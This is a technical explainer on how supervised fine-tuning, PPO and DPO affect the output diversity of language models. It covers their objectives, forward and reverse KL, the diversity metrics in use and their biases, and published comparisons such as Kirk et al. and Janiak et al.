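# Output diversity after DPO, PPO and supervised fine-tuning: which method preserves it best, and why

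## How supervised fine-tuning, PPO and DPO change a model

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples or judgements so that it answers requests instead of continuing them. Fine-tuning tends to make the answers better but also more alike. If a fine-tuned assistant is asked ten times for the opening of a story, several of the openings may share a setting and even a heroine's name. Much of this training uses one or more of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), often run with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains it on scores given to its own answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers with the better one marked. Published comparisons disagree about which method reduces variety least and why.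 One conjecture is that DPO's preference pairs might help keep the model's output varied because the pairs themselves contain varied answers.

This loss of diversity doesn't harm someone who wants one correct fact, but it matters to someone who wants twenty premises for a novel or many independent attempts at a hard problem, because twenty samples that repeat one idea are little more useful than one. Such open-ended requests are common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which described OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reported that 45.6% of the customer prompts in its dataset asked for generated text and another 11.2% for brainstorming. The loss also affects what people write with a model's help. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites two findings from 2024: Padmakumar and He found that people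 produced less varied content when they wrote with a fine-tuned model, and Anderson and colleagues found that people produced ideas less distinct in meaning when they brainstormed with ChatGPT.

### A model as a distribution over answers

For a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. It does so one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

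$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, $T$ is the length of the answer, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Researchers call $\pi_\theta$ a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

Output diversity is a property of this distribution, so it can't be judged from a single answer. For example, two models may have the same most likely reply to a prompt, but one may give it a probability of 5% and the other 95%. Because the probabilities sum to one, training that raises the probability of some answers must lower that of others. Answers also share parameters, so an update on one text changes the probability of many similar texts. For each method, it therefore helps to know which answers the training acts on directly, whether it raises or lowers their probabilities,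 and which probabilities it doesn't directly control.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT needs a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts, each with an answer worth imitating. People may write these answers, or a stronger model may. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

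where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset. At each position the update raises the probability of the token in the example and lowers the alternatives, including those that would have begun an equally good answer. Nothing in the data marks an answer as bad. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draws the contrast with preference methods in these terms: SFT updates the model token by token towards a specific text, while RLHF works on whole responses and includes negative feedback.

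How supervised fine-tuning affects variety depends on the examples. If the dataset holds several different answers to one prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the data. If it holds one answer per prompt, the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model gives only that answer, and variety survives only because the model generalises across prompts and does not fully memorise the data. The number of passes through the data therefore matters. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes, although the loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first, meaning that the model was giving lower probability to the answers people had written to unseen prompts. They continued because reward model scores and human ratings of the model's own answers kept improving.

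### Preferences, a reward model and PPO

RLHF replaces the example answer with a comparison. In Ouyang and colleagues' procedure, a labeller ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 preference pairs. Each pair has a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ ("w" for winning, "l" for losing).

To turn pairs into a score, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden quality $r^*(x,y)$ and that the difference in quality fixes the chance that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

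$$\Pr(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,a)}}{e^{r^*(x,a)} + e^{r^*(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal qualities give 50%; a lead of one point gives 73%. A second network, the reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, learns to reproduce the recorded choices by minimising

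$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma(m_\phi)\right], \qquad m_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $m_\phi$ is the margin by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one, and the average is over the recorded pairs. The reward model scores one answer at a time, so it does not penalize repetition across answers. Ten near-copies of a good story receive the same total score as ten different stories of equal quality.

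The language model then trains against these scores. The objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it, is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the current model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen checkpoint that is usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is defined exactly in a later passage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The larger it is, the closer the model stays to the reference and the less freely it can change to increase reward.

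PPO is a procedure for climbing this objective. The model samples answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score as the KL penalty. A further network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect, and the advantage $A$ is the amount by which the outcome beats that prediction. The update raises the probability of samples with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, limits the size of each step through the clipped objective

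$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}$$

where $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the model that generated the batch and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Once a sample has become more than $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as before, a positive advantage pushes it no further. The clip restrains one batch at a time, though. The starting point resets with each new batch, so a thousand small steps in one direction can still carry the model a long way, and only the KL term ties it to the reference.

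How well that term protects variety is a matter of dispute. Rafailov and colleagues write that the constraint maintains the diversity of generations and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the emphasis elsewhere: the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and the KL term merely opposes it and needs careful tuning. The two positions are compatible. Without a penalty, the best policy gives probability 1 to whichever answer scores highest, even if the runner-up trails by a hair. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows what the penalty adds:

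$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ grows as the distribution spreads out, so the penalty includes a bonus for variety. The other term favours answers with high probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of both terms relative to the reward.

### Direct preference optimisation

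DPO uses the same preference pairs and omits both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective above, whose ideal solution has a known formula. They rearranged that formula to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. What remains is a loss that a programmer can compute directly from the pairs:

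$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d_\theta(y_w) - d_\theta(y_l))\big)\right], \qquad d_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The average is again over the preference pairs, and $d_\theta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model. The loss falls as $d_\theta$ for the chosen answer increases relative to $d_\theta$ for the rejected one. Its gradient pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a weight that is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the difference in $d_\theta$ grows in favor of the chosen answer.

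In DPO, $\beta$ sets how wide the gap must become. For the expression inside the brackets to imply a 90% preference for the chosen answer, $\beta$ times the gap must reach about 2.2. This requires a gap in log-probabilities of about 4.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22 at $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore permits large departures from the reference in DPO, as it does in PPO, but the mechanism differs, and the same $\beta$ may not move a model equally far under the two methods.

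DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' changes in log-probability. The loss is the same whether training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 4 and lowers the rejected one's by 4, or lowers them by 2 and 10, because the gap is 8 in both cases. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further. This matters for diversity because the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not determine which ones. PPO also lowers the probability of samples without specifying which answers should gain it, but it samples again after the update and scores whatever has become more likely. PPO is called on-policy because it trains on the model's fresh samples, while DPO is called offline because it trains on a fixed dataset.

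*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) used the same human writing for both SFT and DPO, in experiments on maths items and essay feedback. For SFT, the human texts were the targets. For DPO, they were the chosen answers, and model-generated texts were the rejected ones. This DPO set-up trains the model directly against what a model tends to write, which SFT never does. DPO was also sensitive to its training settings. On essay feedback, a first attempt with $\beta = 0.2$ and two passes over the data gave unstable training and malformed outputs, so the experimenters halved the learning rate and trained for one pass.

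### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The KL divergence between two distributions changes when they trade places. Let $p$ be a target distribution and $q$ the model's distribution. The forward and the reverse divergence are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Forward KL averages over answers from the target, so it is large when the model gives little probability to answers the target often produces. Reverse KL averages over the model's answers, so it is large when the model produces answers that are rare under the target. An answer the model never gives adds nothing to reverse KL, however common it is in the target.

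A target distribution with two peaks shows the effect. In this example, which uses invented figures, the ideal distribution for a story prompt is split almost evenly between detective stories and love stories, with a small probability of gibberish. Two models approximate it imperfectly. Divergences are calculated with natural logarithms.

| | Target | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|---|
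| Detective story | 49.5% | 98% | 33.3% |
| Love story | 49.5% | 1% | 33.3% |
| Gibberish | 1% | 1% | 33.3% |
| Forward KL | 0 | 1.59 | 0.36 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad model, even though that model produces some gibberish, while reverse KL is lower for the narrow model, which almost never writes love stories. Forward KL is therefore usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a "mode" is a peak in the distribution. Both are zero when the model equals the target, so the direction matters only when the model cannot reach the target or has not reached it yet.

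SFT minimises forward KL, the divergence from the data to the model, because this divergence equals the SFT loss minus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The reward objective includes a penalty on reverse KL, measured from the model to the reference. Lambert also shows that optimising the whole objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the model to a version of the reference distribution reweighted towards high reward. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes lost variety to reverse KL, but explains that it is practical to use because it needs only samples from the model being trained, whereas forward KL is intractable.

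The penalty for omitting outputs is therefore small. If the reference splits its probability equally between two kinds of story, a model that drops one kind and keeps the relative probabilities within the other has a reverse KL of $\log 2$, about 0.69. At $\beta = 0.1$, this subtracts about 0.07 from the reward. The forward KL from the reference to this model would be infinite.

None of this settles which method keeps more variety. SFT covers the peaks in its dataset, but a dataset may have few. Lambert describes an argument by Chen and colleagues (2025) that reverses the expected ranking. When a model already has one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task, forward KL towards the new data pulls probability away from the old peak, while reverse KL can shift the new peak and leave the old one in place. The argument concerns forgetting across tasks, not variety among answers to one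 prompt, but it shows how much the outcome depends on the distribution from which training starts. DPO is the hardest of the three methods to classify as forward or reverse KL. Its derivation begins with the reverse-KL objective, but its loss averages over fixed preference pairs, not the model's own samples, and Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, dispute that it aims at the target its inventors named. Their paper also swaps the labels "forward" and "reverse", so readers comparing papers should check the formulas.

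### The order of the stages

PPO and DPO are usually applied after SFT rather than instead of it. Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model with 33,000, and then ran PPO with 31,000, starting from the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues also start DPO from an SFT checkpoint and keep a frozen copy as the reference. If no such checkpoint exists, they first make one by training on the chosen answers. A comparison of DPO with SFT therefore normally compares SFT followed by DPO with SFT alone. It measures what DPO changes and doesn't capture any diversity lost during SFT, because both models went through that stage.

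One exception is *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which applied DPO to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini without first running its own SFT step. Its $\beta$ is also the reciprocal of the usual coefficient, so a larger value trains the model more strongly on the preferences and keeps it less close to the reference model.

Newer recipes add stages and algorithms. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is related to PPO, samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's average, so it doesn't need a value function. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, runs SFT on about a million examples, then preference tuning on about a million pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable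 rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's training returns to SFT after a long run of reinforcement learning, then applies reinforcement learning again. Every stage affects the finished model's output diversity, and only comparing the checkpoints saved between stages can show which stages reduced it.

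## How output diversity is measured and compared

Two reasonable measures of output diversity can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Most studies sample several answers to each of many prompts and apply a formula to the texts. Depending on the formula, two answers count as different if they use different words, cover different topics, contradict each other or, for programs, behave differently. The formulas also differ on whether bad answers count at all.

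### Variety per prompt and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. Let $O_i$ be the set of $K$ answers that a model gives to prompt $x_i$, let $o_i$ be the first of them, and let $D$ be any formula that turns a set of texts into a score. For $N$ prompts,

$$\text{per-prompt diversity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-prompt diversity} = D(\{o_1, \dots, o_N\})$$

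They used 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The per-prompt score measures how much answers to the same prompt differ, which matters to someone asking for twenty premises. The across-prompt score measures how much answers to different prompts differ. A model could give one fixed plot for each prompt and still score well across prompts, because the prompts differ. Another could vary its plots but open every story with the same phrase. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) reports something like this second pattern. In stories sampled from a Llama and an Olmo model on 1,000 different prompts, the beginnings were especially likely to repeat from one prompt to the next.

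### Words, topics and contradictions

The oldest measures count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. Dividing the number of distinct n-grams in a set of texts by the total gives a ratio that falls as the texts grow, because common words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this by dividing by the number of distinct n-grams that random draws would produce:

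$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - (1 - 1/V)^{C}\right]}$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct n-grams, $C$ the total number and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Kirk and colleagues averaged the score over $n$ from 1 to 5.

EAD measures only wording, so ten paraphrases of one plot can score as high as ten different plots. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* gives a clear example from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished "Think" version, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so anyone using EAD alone would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

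Embedding diversity is meant to capture sameness of meaning under different words. A network such as Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a vector $e_j$, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$D_{\text{emb}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k} \cos(e_j, e_k)$$

Paraphrases score close to 0, but opposites often do too. For example, "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" share a topic and nearly all their words. In slides on the same work, Kirk and Mediratta describe the Sentence-BERT score as measuring "topic or content" diversity, which is a modest and probably accurate label. Nonsense is a more serious problem for comparing training methods, because it lies far from everything else and so it scores as diverse. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama 3.1 models for programs,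 and an embedding measure ranked the base model as the most diverse, although very few of its programs ran.

Researchers disagree about how well these scores track human judgement, even though they cite the same study. Kirk and colleagues cite Tevet and Berant's 2021 study as showing that all the measures they use agree well with people's ratings. Shypula and colleagues interpret it more narrowly. They say it tested whether neural measures detect the variation from raising the sampling temperature and differences in content between human-written texts, and that the measures did worse than people on content. The content test is harder, and it is the relevant one here because changing the training method may alter which ideas appear as well as how random the wording is.

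Contradiction scores count answers that say opposite things as different. A natural language inference (NLI) model classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The diversity score rises with contradictions and falls with entailments. Kirk and colleagues gave the NLI model single sentences drawn from the answers, because whole answers would have been unlike its training data. Mistakes can also raise the score, because wrong answers can contradict each other. In the Olmo 3 experiments, suppressing the Think model's written reasoning raised its contradiction score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0.70 to 0.87, while embedding diversity did not change and accuracy fell by 18%. The paper attributes the higher score to a wider range of wrong answers.

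### Counting clusters

An average distance hides how the answers group together. The Vendi Score addresses this by estimating an effective number of distinct answers. It takes the $K \times K$ table of similarities between answers, divides it by $K$, finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ (which sum to one) and computes

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi Score of $K$ answers is 1 if they are all identical and $K$ if they have nothing in common. If 16 answers form two groups of eight, identical within each group and completely different between groups, the average pairwise distance is 0.53 and the Vendi Score is 2. If every pair is instead 0.53 apart, the average distance is the same, but the Vendi Score is about 7.7. A writer choosing among drafts would find the second set much more useful. For Olmo 3, the score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about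 1.8 in the finished models, out of a possible 16. These figures are based on Sentence-BERT similarities, so any errors in those similarities affect the scores.

### Syntax trees and language-model judges

For code, a parser can convert each program into a syntax tree, which records its structure (such as a loop containing a condition) but not its layout. Shypula and colleagues standardised the variable names, then divided the number of distinct subtrees of height 4 in each pair of programs by the total number of such subtrees. The Olmo 3 study used the Jaccard distance, the share of the two programs' combined subtrees that appear in only one of them. Both measures treat a loop and a recursive function as different even if they return identical results. But changing one plus sign to a minus may change every output while leaving most of the tree intact. Programs with syntax errors have no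 tree, so the measures exclude them.

Stories can't be parsed as programs can, so some researchers ask another language model to compare them. Shypula and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini rate the overlap in concept and theme between two stories, using 32 randomly drawn pairs from each set. Such a judge can recognise that two differently worded stories share a twist. But Shypula and colleagues note that little research has tested whether language models judge diversity reliably. When they tried a gpt-4o-mini judge on programs, its scores mainly followed the sampling temperature and did not seem to reflect quality.

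### Length bias

Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers their ratio of distinct words to total words. For example, a hypothetical 50-word answer with 40 distinct words has a ratio of 0.80, while a 200-word answer with 110 distinct words has a ratio of 0.55 despite its larger vocabulary. Deshpande and colleagues found that a standard entropy measure of diversity also fell with length in stories by Llama and Olmo models, as did the scores from ArmoRM, a reward model they used to judge quality.

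Selecting texts by such a measure strongly favoured shorter ones. Deshpande and colleagues reproduced the selection step of DivPO, an earlier method that builds preference pairs by favouring diverse answers. The chosen stories were on average 49.9 words shorter than the rejected ones, whereas the average difference before selection was 0.68 words. When they required the two stories in a pair to be within five words of each other in length, the average difference was 1.35 words. These measures concern variety within one text, but length also biases n-gram counts over a pooled set of answers. It is less clear in which direction length biases embedding distance, if at all.

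Training methods can change the length of a model's answers, which complicates comparisons of their diversity. Kirk and colleagues observe that RLHF models tend to write more than others, so a measure that favours short texts could show a loss of diversity when the answers had only become longer. They found no meaningful differences in diversity between their instruction-following models, which wrote long answers, and suspected this was because the measures were designed for sentence-length outputs. They restricted the analysis to summaries.

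EAD removes part of the bias. Deshpande and colleagues propose another correction, the Diversity Decile, which adjusts a text's score for its length. A stricter approach is to compare equal lengths of text. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) cut each answer to its first 128 or 512 words, kept only correct answers, and averaged the Jaccard distance between their sets of word pairs. A question counted only if both models had at least two correct answers that were long enough, and every question had equal weight. This method holds length, correctness and the mix of questions constant, but it discards the ends of answers and every question that either model nearly always fails. The answers for Olmo 3 kept their full length, and a separate check found that length did not explain the models' ranking.

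### Effective semantic diversity

Random characters are extremely diverse. Shypula and colleagues therefore count only differences among answers that meet some standard, and call the result effective semantic diversity. Their definition needs a validity function $V(g)$, equal to 1 if an answer $g$ is acceptable and 0 if not, and a function $S(g)$ that returns its meaning. For a set $\mathcal{P}$ of $K$ answers to one prompt, the score is the number of distinct valid meanings per sample:

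$$\text{Div}_{\text{fixed}}(\mathcal{P}) = \frac{\big|\{S(g) : g \in \mathcal{P},\ V(g) = 1\}\big|}{K}$$

They applied this to 108 open-ended programming tasks, which specified the form of the input but not what the program should do. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input. Two programs are semantically equivalent if their outputs match on every test. This method needs no judge, but its standard is low. A function that returns its input unchanged is valid, and adding 1 to the result makes it a semantically different program.

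Suppose model A gives ten answers, of which four are valid and all four differ, while model B gives ten valid answers, six of them distinct. B scores higher on distinct valid answers per sample (0.6 to 0.4), but A scores higher on the share of valid answers that are distinct (100% to 60%). Part of A's lead on the second measure comes from having fewer valid answers, which leaves less room for repeats. If four of B's distinct answers occur twice and two occur once, four answers drawn at random from B's ten would include about 3.5 distinct ones on average, or 87%. Shypula and colleagues found that the distinct share of valid answers fell for the same model as the sample grew.

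For subsets of varying size they therefore use a second formula, the average over all pairs of a distance $d$:

$$\text{Div}_{\text{pair}}(\mathcal{P}) = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{j<k} d(g_j, g_k), \qquad d(g,g') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if both are invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if both are valid and } S(g) = S(g') \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As the sample grows, this average converges to a constant, the probability that two random answers differ. But "otherwise" includes pairs with one valid and one invalid answer. Two identical valid programs and two broken ones form six pairs, four of them mixed, so the score is 4/6 even though the set contains only one distinct valid program. This flaw can reverse a ranking. In the table below, model C produces five copies of one valid program and five failures. All ten of model D's programs are valid. Eight of them are identical, and the other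 two differ from those eight and from each other.

| Model | Valid answers | Distinct valid answers | Distinct valid per sample | Pairwise, all ten | Pairwise, valid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| D | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

C scores higher than D on the pairwise measure over all ten answers, even though it has only a third as many usable programs. The paper's main code results appear to avoid this problem. Its appendix explains that $\text{Div}_{\text{fixed}}$ was adequate for most experiments, because every model supplied 32 programs per task, and that the analysis restricted to valid programs needed $\text{Div}_{\text{pair}}$. That analysis has no mixed pairs because it excludes invalid programs.

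For stories, where validity is a matter of degree, a language model scores quality from 0 to 1 and the distance becomes

$$d(g,g') = V(g)\,V(g')\,\big(1 - \text{Sim}(g,g')\big)$$

A story with zero quality now adds nothing to the score. However, the metric multiplies each pair's dissimilarity by the quality of both stories. Two stories of quality 0.9 get a weight of 0.81, while two of quality 0.6 get 0.36, so the weaker model's pairs must be 2.25 times as dissimilar to get the same score. A high score may therefore reflect the quality of the stories more than their diversity.

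Whether to count invalid answers depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone who will take 32 samples and keep whatever works should look at the number of distinct valid answers per sample, but diversity among valid answers alone is a better test of whether training narrowed a model's repertoire. On code, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid answers per sample than SFT models, but their valid answers were generally less diverse. The Olmo 3 study reports embedding diversity both for all answers and for correct ones. On IFEval, which tests compliance with explicit instructions, 83.4% of the fall in diversity remained when only correct answers were counted. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, less than 10% remained, so most of the lost diversity was among incorrect answers.

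### What a fair comparison needs

A ranking of training methods is informative only if the models differ in little besides method. They should start from the same checkpoint, and the preference pairs used for DPO should also be used to train PPO's reward model. Few comparisons of published models meet these conditions. Shypula and colleagues pair models within a family, but they usually label each model by the most aggressive algorithm used to train it. The Tülu 3 models they label as reinforcement learning had already gone through DPO, so comparing them with the DPO models shows the effect of adding reinforcement learning after DPO, not the effect of using PPO instead of DPO.

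The test prompts, their format and the sampling temperature $T$ should match too. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T = 0.6$, a choice between two tokens at 80% and 20% becomes roughly 91% and 9%. Kirk and colleagues sampled at $T = 1$, while the Olmo 3 study used 0.6 for every model, including the base model, whose recommended setting is 1. The two studies' absolute scores are therefore not comparable. Even when models share a temperature, the comparison covers only that setting. When Shypula and colleagues varied the temperature, effective semantic diversity was lower at both extremes, because low temperatures led to repetition and high temperatures led to broken programs.

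The most demanding comparisons match models on quality or on KL divergence from the reference model, because a model that has barely trained keeps nearly all its diversity but has learned almost nothing. Matching on KL shows how much diversity each method loses for a given divergence from the reference. Averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own samples gives an estimate of the KL. This works for comparing DPO with PPO, but not for comparing either with SFT, because the SFT model is usually the reference and so has a KL of zero. Matching on quality is better there. For example, two Olmo 3 models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but one had twice the diversity among its correct answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved that model's accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the other.

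Without such matching, the training settings can determine which method appears to preserve more diversity. In an invented example, DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ beats the SFT model's answers 55% of the time and has an embedding diversity of 0.30. With $\beta = 0.05$, it wins 70% of the time and has a diversity of 0.15. PPO wins 63% of the time and has a diversity of 0.22. A comparison that included only DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ would show DPO preserving more diversity than PPO, and one that included only $\beta = 0.05$ would show the reverse. All three points lie on the same straight line when diversity is plotted against win rate, so the data give no reason to prefer either method.

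A larger $\beta$ does not necessarily preserve variety. Kirk and colleagues found that raising PPO's KL coefficient reduced performance, as expected, but also reduced per-prompt diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which proposes a variant of RLHF designed to keep outputs varied, has a better format for such comparisons because it reports reward scores beside diversity scores and repeats the test at several KL coefficients and temperatures.

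If a preference pair appears in the data with only one label, DPO's loss on it keeps falling however far apart the two responses' probabilities move. How far the model moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps, not on $\beta$ alone. A higher learning rate usually moves it further in the same number of steps.

SFT has the same sensitivity. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three checkpoints taken after different amounts of supervised training on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. It recorded the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, pass@1 (the success rate of a single attempt) and pass@K (the share of problems that at least one of $K$ attempts solves). A large gap between pass@1 and pass@K means that repeated attempts differ enough to solve problems that a single attempt often misses.

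| Supervised training | Token entropy | Pass@1 | Gap between pass@K and pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.281 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Long | 0.024 | 15.8 | 11.2 |

The moderate and long SFT checkpoints perform almost equally on a single attempt, but the longer training removed most of the token entropy and about a quarter of the gap. A preference-tuned model could therefore look more diverse than the long checkpoint but less diverse than the moderate one. The two measures also rank the checkpoints differently, with entropy highest after short training and the gap largest after moderate training. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise separates the diversity of token predictions from that of complete outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect them differently.

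## What direct comparisons of the three methods found

### PPO against supervised fine-tuning

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with PPO in 2023 but did not include DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced that year. They used separate models for summarising texts and for following general instructions. On summaries, PPO lowered both per-prompt and across-prompt diversity relative to SFT, in wording as well as meaning. On general instructions, they found no meaningful difference in diversity. PPO generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data.

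In a single experiment, raising the KL coefficient lowered PPO's per-prompt diversity. This is surprising because a higher coefficient keeps PPO closer to the SFT model, which gave more varied summaries than PPO did. The result makes it hard to believe that PPO loses variety only because it moves too far from the SFT model.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, reused the instruction-following part of this design and added DPO. They started with one SFT version of LLaMA-7B, trained on the AlpacaFarm instruction dataset, and ran PPO and DPO from that checkpoint on the same preference data, a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety examples. They also ran two methods related to DPO. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each answer rather than a preference between two answers, and odds ratio preference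 optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to the SFT loss and drops the reference model. They sampled 16 answers for each test prompt.

The scores below are for sampling at temperature 1. AlpacaFarm's own held-out prompts resemble the training data. AlpacaEval is a separate set of instructions, Sequential Instructions contains harder ones, and the last set asks for summaries of Reddit posts. The NLI score here rises when answers fail to entail each other, whereas Kirk and colleagues' version rises when answers contradict each other.

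| Test set | Measure | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | Sentence-BERT | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.246 |
| AlpacaFarm | NLI | 0.629 | 0.651 | 0.633 |
| AlpacaFarm | EAD | 0.680 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| AlpacaEval | Sentence-BERT | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.261 |
| AlpacaEval | NLI | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.757 |
| AlpacaEval | EAD | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| Sequential Instructions | Sentence-BERT | 0.211 | 0.209 | 0.188 |
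| Sequential Instructions | NLI | 0.705 | 0.734 | 0.703 |
| Sequential Instructions | EAD | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Reddit summaries | Sentence-BERT | 0.370 | 0.340 | 0.362 |
| Reddit summaries | NLI | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| Reddit summaries | EAD | 0.848 | 0.828 | 0.850 |

PPO scores above SFT in nine of the twelve rows. Janiak and colleagues write that every preference method except ORPO reduced Sentence-BERT diversity relative to SFT. Their figures support this for DPO and KTO, but PPO is above SFT on AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval. PPO's clearest losses are in Sentence-BERT and EAD on the Reddit summaries. Kirk and colleagues reported a difference in the same direction for summaries, even though only about 0.7% of the instruction data for Janiak and colleagues' models involved summarising.

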